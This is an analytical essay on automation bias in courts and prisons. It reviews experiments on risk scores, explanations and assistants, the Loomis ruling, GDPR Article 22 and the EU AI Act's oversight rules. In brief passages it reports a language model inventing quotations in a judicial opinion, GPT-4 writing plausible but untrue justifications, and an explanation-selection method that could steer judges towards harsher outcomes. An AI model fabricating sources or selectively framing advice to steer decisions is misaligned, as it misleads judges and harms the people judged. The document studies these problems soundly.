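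Later experiments had mixed results when they asked people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This increased over-reliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student support, but it made people less likely to follow wrong ratings in Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging guilt. The difficulty of the cases may explain the difference. Agudo and colleagues chose cases that people could easily solve alone, so participants usually had a sound answer to stick to when they saw a wrong rating. It is harder to predict who will drop out of university or be re-arrested, and unaided people predict re-arrest correctly only about six times in ten. If this explanation is correct, judging first will give judges the least protection in hard cases, where they most need help.

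A pause is a simpler way to make people think. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, people answered science questions with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after every question. When a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the program showed the AI's answer and then blocked the final decision for ten seconds. This reduced mistakes in using the advice and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the program displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before showing the answer, which did not help. Participants had an answer to consider only during the first delay, but the two delays also applied at different levels of trust, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

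### Warnings and explanations

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required COMPAS scores to carry warnings. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, using 50 past cases and 878 American lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

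The result resembles the cut-off model, in which an estimate changes but stays on the same side of the line between release and detention. A general warning also contains no information about which scores are wrong, so a judge who learns that a tool makes many mistakes still has no reason to reject one defendant's score rather than another's.

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared two ways of explaining an individual defendant's score. A factual explanation listed the facts that raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual explanation showed three invented versions of the defendant whose scores fell on the other side of the line between high risk and lower risk.

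In one study, 559 people rated, from 0 to 10, the chance that each of 30 defendants would commit another crime before trial. One group saw no score, and another saw a model's score without an explanation. Four groups saw the score with one of two kinds of explanation, in either a fuller or a shorter version. For counterfactual explanations, the fuller "diverse" version could change any of the six facts in the model, while the shorter "selective" version changed only age, previous convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

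The researchers measured how much of the model's advantage over unaided people each group captured:

gain = (group's accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (model's accuracy − unaided accuracy)

People who saw the score without an explanation captured 56% of the advantage, compared with 54% and 47% for the factual explanations and 45% and 38% for the counterfactual ones. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone.

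The diverse counterfactuals did help when the model's score was wrong (p < 0.05). They may have helped by exposing flaws in the model. One participant noticed that it would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had more juvenile charges, which makes little sense. A list of important facts could hide such a flaw. But this was the only significant result among the four explanations. If the four tests were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Accuracy over all cases was also no better than with the unexplained score, so participants may have done worse when the score was correct, offsetting the gain.

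The effect on trust is unclear because only participants shown diverse counterfactuals rated the model's accuracy in line with its actual performance. But when Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight judges, the judges first misread counterfactual explanations and then ignored them, so a court would have to test whether its own judges could use them.

### Choosing what to show, and when

Long explanations may fail because people don't know which parts matter. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by having an algorithm choose which parts to include. The advice came from a statistical model whose predictions were correct for 62% of defendants. For each of eight facts about a defendant, GPT-4, an older language model, wrote a short analysis of how that fact might have led to the prediction. GPT-4 had no access to the statistical model's workings, so its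 analyses were plausible justifications rather than true explanations.

In a first experiment on recidivism with 150 people, showing all eight analyses together, or one at a time in random order, made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. The researchers then built the selection algorithm, which works in four steps:

1. It predicts what people would decide about the defendant without help and combines this with the statistical model's prediction. The result is a "target decision", which should be right more often than either source alone.
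2. Using data on how earlier participants responded, it estimates how likely the person now is to make the target decision, and how each analysis would change that.
3. It shows the analysis with the best expected result, taking into account the analyses it could show afterwards.
4. The person agrees or disagrees with the analysis, and the algorithm updates its estimate. It stops when no remaining analysis should make the target decision more likely.

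The value of an analysis is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the probability that a participant makes the target decision after seeing the analysis and the probability before. Suppose a participant has a 50% chance of making the target decision. An analysis of the defendant's age would raise this to 60%, for a value of log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18. An analysis of the charge would lower it to 45%, for a value of −0.11. The algorithm shows the analysis of age. If an analysis of previous convictions would then raise the chance from 60% to 66%, the algorithm shows that too, and the two values add up to log(0.66/0.50) = 0.28.

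In a test with 397 people, over-reliance was significantly lower with this selection than with the prediction alone (p = 0.002). It was also lower than the rate at which people without advice made the same errors. Under-reliance did not change significantly. Li and colleagues show the size of these changes only in a chart. Accuracy was higher than with any other way of presenting the analyses, but they report no significant gain over the prediction alone. Despite the paper's title, the results concern decisions rather than stated trust.

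Participants saw an average of 2.5 analyses per defendant, compared with 4.7 when the order was random. In a follow-up that equalised the number, the algorithm's selection still led to more accurate decisions, so which analyses participants saw mattered as well as how many.

The method works largely by showing one side of the argument. When the target decision matched the statistical model's prediction, 64% of the first analyses supported that prediction, compared with only 23% when it did not match. Participants may therefore have relied on the selection of analyses instead of the prediction, and the over-reliance figure does not count this. Li and colleagues warn that someone could set a different target and use the same method to push judges towards harsher treatment of a particular group. A judge who saw only two or three reasonable analyses would be unlikely to notice.

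*Adjust for Trust* describes a system that varies its help according to the user's stated trust. The researchers first tested whether trust predicts reliance, using lay people who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

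Across the tasks, trust and the switch rate correlated at 0.80 to 0.95, far above the 0.25 in the student support experiment. Much of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers averaged the switch rate at each level of trust before calculating the correlation. Suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust of 0 to 60% at a trust of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. Trust then correlates at 1 with the averaged rates but at only about 0.19 with individual decisions. Trust can therefore have a clear effect on average and still be a poor predictor of a single decision. The constant feedback may also have made trust follow the AI's performance more closely than it could in a court.

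The system added reasons in favour of the AI's answer when trust was low, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. In a test with a small language model as the adviser, over-reliance at high trust was 42% with this system and 56% without it, while under-reliance at low trust was 44% with it and 65% without it. Showing the same kind of explanation in every case generally helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because people stopped reading closely.

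These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people. The figures for the language model also cover only moments when trust was high or low, and the system's behaviour can affect which participants reach those moments. If counter-arguments lower the trust of careful participants, for example, the remaining high-trust decisions come from people who are less careful, on average, than those in the comparison group. Experiments with a simulated AI avoided this problem by also comparing decisions at every level of trust. Participants who received both kinds of explanation, depending on their trust, still made the most accurate decisions. A court would also have to measure trust after every case. The researchers tried to infer it from the course of the interaction, but their methods were poor at detecting when it was high or low.

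### Deciding in groups

A colleague might notice a mistake that one person misses. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 people, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend while COMPAS's prediction was on the screen. 93 people worked alone, and 233 worked in groups of two or three that had to reach agreement in a chat room.

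Groups accepted 68% of COMPAS's wrong predictions, while individuals accepted 53%. Groups also rejected fewer of its correct predictions, 24% against 37%. Accuracy was 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups were more willing than individuals to follow COMPAS, but not noticeably better at judging when to follow it.

One reason for the increase, according to the chat logs, is that some groups used the prediction to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." But part of the increase may come from majority voting rather than deference. If each of three people independently has a 60% chance of giving the same answer as COMPAS, their majority will match it 65% of the time. The groups matched it 73% of the time. To measure the effect of the advice itself, the experiment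 would have needed groups that did not see COMPAS's predictions.

The experiment did not measure trust directly. Group members gave the AI somewhat more credit for correct decisions than individuals did. They were also more confident than individuals when they rejected wrong advice, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. A court might value these effects, but deciding in groups does not by itself remedy over-reliance. Groups whose members judged defendants in more varied ways followed COMPAS less, but again were no more accurate.

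### Advice that people can check against documents

Unlike whether a defendant will reoffend, some legal questions can be answered from the case file. When a debt collector sues someone who does not respond, a US court can issue a default judgment, which decides the case without hearing the other side. In California, court staff must first check that the collector's documents meet certain requirements, such as proof of the last payment.

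In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues used a language model to build an assistant for this review. The assistant retrieves relevant pages, extracts quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear in the original documents. It then recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and links the recommendation to the passages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

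Students with the assistant were more accurate by about 4.9 percentage points (a relative improvement of 5.6%) and took 25.9% less time per requirement. Their confidence did not rise significantly, and the study did not measure trust. The table shows accuracy on five of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
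| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

Students with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone on every requirement in the table except the last. In the pretrial experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people given a risk score did worse than the score alone, whatever explanation they saw.

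The ability to check the advice may explain the difference. A student who doubts a payment date can open the highlighted page and may settle the question in seconds. The time savings support this explanation. Students saved about 30% of their time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a fact, but 19% on the history of ownership, which takes more reasoning.

But the study can't isolate the effect of checking, because no group used the assistant without its citations. The assistant was also much more accurate than a recidivism model. Students who accepted every recommendation without opening a page would still have done better than students working alone. On four of the seven requirements, students with the assistant scored one or two points higher than the assistant itself. This suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes, but differences that small may be chance.

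Easy checking did not guarantee better accuracy either. Students only had to look in known places to compare the judgment requested with the original complaint. Those with the assistant caught 18 of 19 defects, compared with 11 for those without it. But the reported rates imply that the students with the assistant also wrongly rejected about 20 valid cases instead of 14, so their overall accuracy was the same.

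A better test would give all participants equally accurate recommendations, show the source passages to only half of the participants, and include enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. It should also last longer than the four-hour study, since staff may stop opening the citations after months of finding them correct. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

Courts could already link each factor in the PSA to the court record behind it, so that a judge could check whether a clerk had counted the same missed hearing twice. This would help her catch a score based on wrong facts, but not identify a defendant who would come to court despite a correctly calculated high score.

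### What the measures cost

Measures that make people think usually take time. A ten-second pause in each of forty hearings adds less than seven minutes to a judge's day, but writing down a reasoned judgement before each score could add much more. The default-judgment assistant saved time because it took over the search. A risk score doesn't save time in this way if the judge still has to read the whole file to decide whether to believe it.

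Measures against over-reliance can also make people reject correct advice, a harm that is less visible. In the earlier example of 100 cases, people switched to right advice nine times and to wrong advice six times. Suppose a warning makes them switch a third less often, whether the advice is right or wrong. They now switch to right advice six times and to wrong advice four times. Over-reliance caused by the advice falls from 40% to 27%, but accuracy also falls, from 73% to 72%. If the warning had prevented only the two harmful switches, accuracy would have risen to 75%.

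Whether it is acceptable for a measure to make judges reject more advice depends on the errors that result. A court that considers needless detention much worse than failing to predict an arrest might accept the measure if it applied only to scores that favour detention. The measure would be a bad choice for that court if it also made judges reject correct low scores and detain people who were safe to release.

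User satisfaction is a poor way to choose between measures. If a probation service tried coloured explanations in one office and a compulsory first judgement in another, then asked staff which they preferred, they might choose the explanations because these are pleasant and take little effort. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were not the ones users rated best. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant relationship between how useful people considered an explanation and how accurate their predictions were, so asking people whether the explanations were useful would not have shown whom they helped.

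An unpopular measure isn't necessarily effective, though. Among the explanations Ibrahim and colleagues tested, the selective counterfactuals had the lowest usefulness ratings and the smallest gain in accuracy. Dislike can also make a measure fail in practice if busy officers type any first judgement just to see the score. A satisfaction survey is still useful for finding out whether staff are likely to work around a measure.

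## Whether a human final decision protects the person judged

Lawmakers and courts have mostly chosen a simpler safeguard than a compulsory pause or first judgement, which is to leave the final decision to a person. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person makes the final decision.
2. That person can recognise wrong advice.
3. When she recognises it, she will act on it.
4. The advice is therefore safe to use.

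The first premise formally holds in every court and prison described so far, but it can mean little in practice. Catalan officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, whereas the judge in Dane County departed from the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The second premise has the weakest support. In one experiment, people who read text explanations switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. Child-welfare staff who could consult other records did better. The third premise fails when a judge detains someone only because she fears blame. It partly fails when people see that a rating is wrong but correct it only to "medium", as many did in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment.

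If reviewers recognise and correct only some of an instrument's errors, that is not enough to show that a human final decision protects the person judged. Suppose an instrument wrongly rates 100 people as high risk, and a reviewer recognises 40 of these errors and acts on 30. The other 70 people still bear the consequences of a wrong score. The argument is incomplete unless somebody decides whether that number is acceptable.

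### Errors a judge can recognise

Human review is a reasonable safeguard against mistakes of fact but a poor one against ordinary errors of prediction. Suppose a man has a high PSA score for missing court. If a clerk counted someone else's missed hearing, a careful judge can find the mistake in the court record. If the man missed a hearing because he was in hospital, his lawyer can tell the judge. But if the score is correctly calculated and he is one of the many people with that score who would come to court anyway, the file may contain nothing that distinguishes him from those who would not. To protect people like him, a court would have to change how it treats everyone with the same score, for instance by offering supervision instead of detention.

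### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set out how judges in the state may use COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales, and a warning that risk scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores should help determine the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

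Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said that he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that, despite the secrecy, he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score.

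The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The score must also come with written warnings:

- The company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors.
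- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The corrections department was the intended user, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

These limits are difficult to apply. The same ruling lets a judge use a low score to divert someone from prison, but that means using the score to help decide who goes there. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She used "rely" to mean depending on the score or placing full confidence in it, which is much narrower than letting it shift a decision.

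Suppose two defendants have the same record and committed the same crime, but one has a high score and the other a low one. If the judge gives them the same sentence, the score had no effect. If she gives the defendant with the high score an extra year, that year is due to the score, even though his record alone would support either sentence. The requirement to give other reasons therefore affects how she justifies the sentence but does not limit how much the score changes it.

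The court also accepted weak evidence about the score's influence. At a later hearing, the judge who had sentenced Loomis said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, because the crime was serious and Loomis had a long record. But he had seen the score before sentencing, so nobody could compare the sentence with one he had chosen without it. His statement was his own account of his reasoning, given after Loomis had challenged him. A defendant who alleges reliance on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is very hard without a record of what the judge thought before seeing the score.

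The judge also said COMPAS had reinforced his other findings, including Loomis's history. Yet the court noted that the scores are based largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same convictions twice.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A sentencing judge with less time is unlikely to know more about when the score is wrong, and the required warnings do not include that information. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's test on lay people, the warnings did not change bail decisions.

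### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

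In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited a defence that the word "solely" seems to allow. Under this defence, a bank can say that a person decided if an employee approves each refusal that a computer suggests. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

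The court held that calculating the score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would lose her right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to provide one, and the bank generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

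Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depended on this factual finding about how lenders behave. The finding measures how often lenders agreed with low scores, so it does not show how many of those applicants they would have refused anyway. It is still better evidence than a lender's assurance that a person decides, and a court could ask a prison service for the equivalent figure, such as the share of prisoners rated high risk who receive leave. But the ruling concerned credit and did not decide whether Article 22 covers risk scores in prisons or criminal courts. RisCanvi also differs from a credit score because staff enter their own assessments before the program calculates a level.

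The ruling also leaves applicants dependent on human review. If one of the exceptions allows an automated decision, the safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention. The applicant can then have a person reconsider the score, but that person may not recognise an error or act on it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and bans some predictions of crime. Its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

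The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the official guidelines set a high threshold, and crime-prediction systems that fall outside the ban count as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. The Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending in this category. It also defines law enforcement to include carrying out criminal penalties, which could cover a prison service. In *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) considers courts' use of predictive decision support in criminal cases clearly high-risk.

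She also notes that some legal tools follow fixed rules and may not meet the formal definition of AI. The Act might therefore not cover older instruments such as RisCanvi's short scale for violence inside prison, which adds up points that experts chose by hand. A wrong level on that scale can still harm a prisoner as much as a wrong prediction from a machine-learning model.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give these people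 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A power to override makes the first premise true, and training may help with the second. But a person can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a software company that describes automation bias in its manual still can't control how much time a judge has for each hearing.

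The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Article 14 does not require this for risk scores, and requiring it might not help. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, groups accepted more of COMPAS's wrong predictions than individuals did. But those groups had to reach agreement in a chat room, and separate reviews might work better.

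None of these duties binds the users of a recidivism score yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile issued guidance on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

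### Oversight as an excuse for a weak tool

Ben Green, who ran the *Disparate Interactions* experiment with Yiling Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He says the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the rules require, and that promising it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can answer any doubt about accuracy or bias by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may take the blame when the tool fails.

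*Loomis* fits this description quite well. The Wisconsin court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including the lack of a local validation study, but allowed its use on the understanding that judges would take those doubts into account. Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before anyone uses the tool.

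His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every kind of error. Law students using a language-model assistant caught nearly every defect when they only had to compare two documents. The claim is much stronger for forecasts of reoffending, where a reviewer often has nothing to check the score against.

*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, an author's summary of a case study of COMPAS, explains why a judge might follow a score she doubts. The score can be criticised because it predicts recorded events such as arrests. But her own judgement is also hard to defend, because the institution treats the score as the scientific view. She can blame the score if she follows a high one and turns out to be wrong, whereas if she rejects it, she has to justify the decision personally.

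An explanation of the score can make this worse. Suppose a man's high score depends mostly on earlier arrests, and one in three such predictions is wrong. The explanation lists "prior arrests" as the main factor, and the judge writes that she detained him because of his prior arrests. She has used an explanation of why the program produced a score to justify holding him in jail. Her reason reads like an ordinary legal one, and the one-in-three chance of error appears nowhere in her decision.

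The case study develops a concept and does not measure how often judges behave this way. The Dane County judge, who usually departed from the PSA towards leniency, is a counterexample to its account of blame. It proposes using models simple enough for anyone to follow, together with a real right to contest their output. Simplicity alone seems insufficient, as the paper acknowledges. Officials rarely disagree with RisCanvi, even though parts of it are simple enough to calculate by hand.

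### What the person adds

The best argument for keeping a human decision-maker is that no score includes every relevant fact. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with instruments such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances these instruments do not measure. It also warned that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. A judge can see that the record contains no violence. She may still be wrong to dismiss the score, since such people may be more violent than average, but she can ask about circumstances the score leaves out.

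Removing the human decision-maker would cause other errors. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to needless bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did.

Removing the tool is not an obvious solution either. The Wisconsin court defended COMPAS partly on the grounds that officials had often decided on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit, without tested facts. Scores also made lay people more accurate in Green and Chen's experiments, although the PSA made no clear difference to the Dane County judge's errors. The Dane County evidence supports keeping the judge more clearly than keeping the score.

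This argument is a valid objection to letting the instrument decide alone, but Green doesn't propose that. The fact that a judge can improve on a score doesn't show that a particular prison official with a confirmation button does so.

### Language models in legal work

Language models can generate false support for their conclusions, a problem that risk scores do not have. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, reports that Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025. The opinion contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings and statements that the defendants had never made. She presents it as an example of hallucination, the production of plausible but false text.

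She argues that hallucination and over-reliance reinforce each other. Readers have little reason to check a fluent draft, and invented sources make its reasoning impossible to trace. Article 14 then guarantees oversight in form only, because the person in charge reviews an explanation that has no connection to the law. She concludes that lawyers and courts should show strong restraint in using such systems.

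The incident shows that false citations can get past a court's own review, but one withdrawn opinion can't establish how often this happens or how often newer models invent sources. Invented quotations are also easier to detect than wrong predictions, because anyone can look up a cited case but nobody can check whether a detained man would have come to court. Human review is therefore more promising for citations, provided that somebody checks them. Worledge and colleagues' assistant made checking easier by linking its recommendations to passages in the case file. Readers can't check a language model's persuasive explanation of a risk score in this way, and according to the case study of COMPAS, the explanation may not reflect how the score was produced.

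### Evidence of oversight that a court could demand

If a prison service is accused of rubber-stamping AI advice, a staff survey would do little to settle the question, because how much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Staff may like a system precisely because it saves them from reading the file. A quiz on automation bias would be no better, because it would test only whether staff know the term.

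A court or regulator would learn more from records of decisions:

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement recorded before the score, and the final decision | How often the score changes decisions, and in which direction | Staff may enter any answer to reach the score |
| Decisions in cases where the score is withheld at random | The score's overall effect on detention or leave | Small offices have too few cases |
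| Closed cases with planted errors | Whether staff reject wrong scores more often than right ones | Staff may take more care during a test |
| Documents opened and time spent | Whether staff could have checked the score | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Written reasons for confirming and for overriding | Whether staff use facts that the score lacks | Staff may think of the reasons afterwards |

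The regulator should not simply demand a minimum number of overrides, because an office could meet a quota set at Wisconsin's 10% by rejecting ten correct scores in every hundred. The regulator could detect this with the planted errors. An office that rejects 12 of 20 wrong scores and only 2 of 20 right ones is distinguishing between them, unlike one that rejects 12 of each.

The records should also count overrides of high and low ratings separately, because staff who only ever raise low ratings protect no prisoner.

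The regulator would then have to find out whether staff are free to disagree with a rating. It could compare how much paperwork officials must complete to confirm a rating and to change one, and check what happened to officials whose overrides turned out badly. A staff survey would also be useful, because the records may not show whether staff fear punishment for an override.

The person judged can also supply evidence if he can see the facts behind his score. Loomis could check the answers about his record, but not how COMPAS weighed them. Suppose 200 prisoners dispute their RisCanvi levels in a year and the prison service changes none. The levels might all be correct. To check, a court could draw 20 of those files at random and have someone who has not seen the original levels reassess them.
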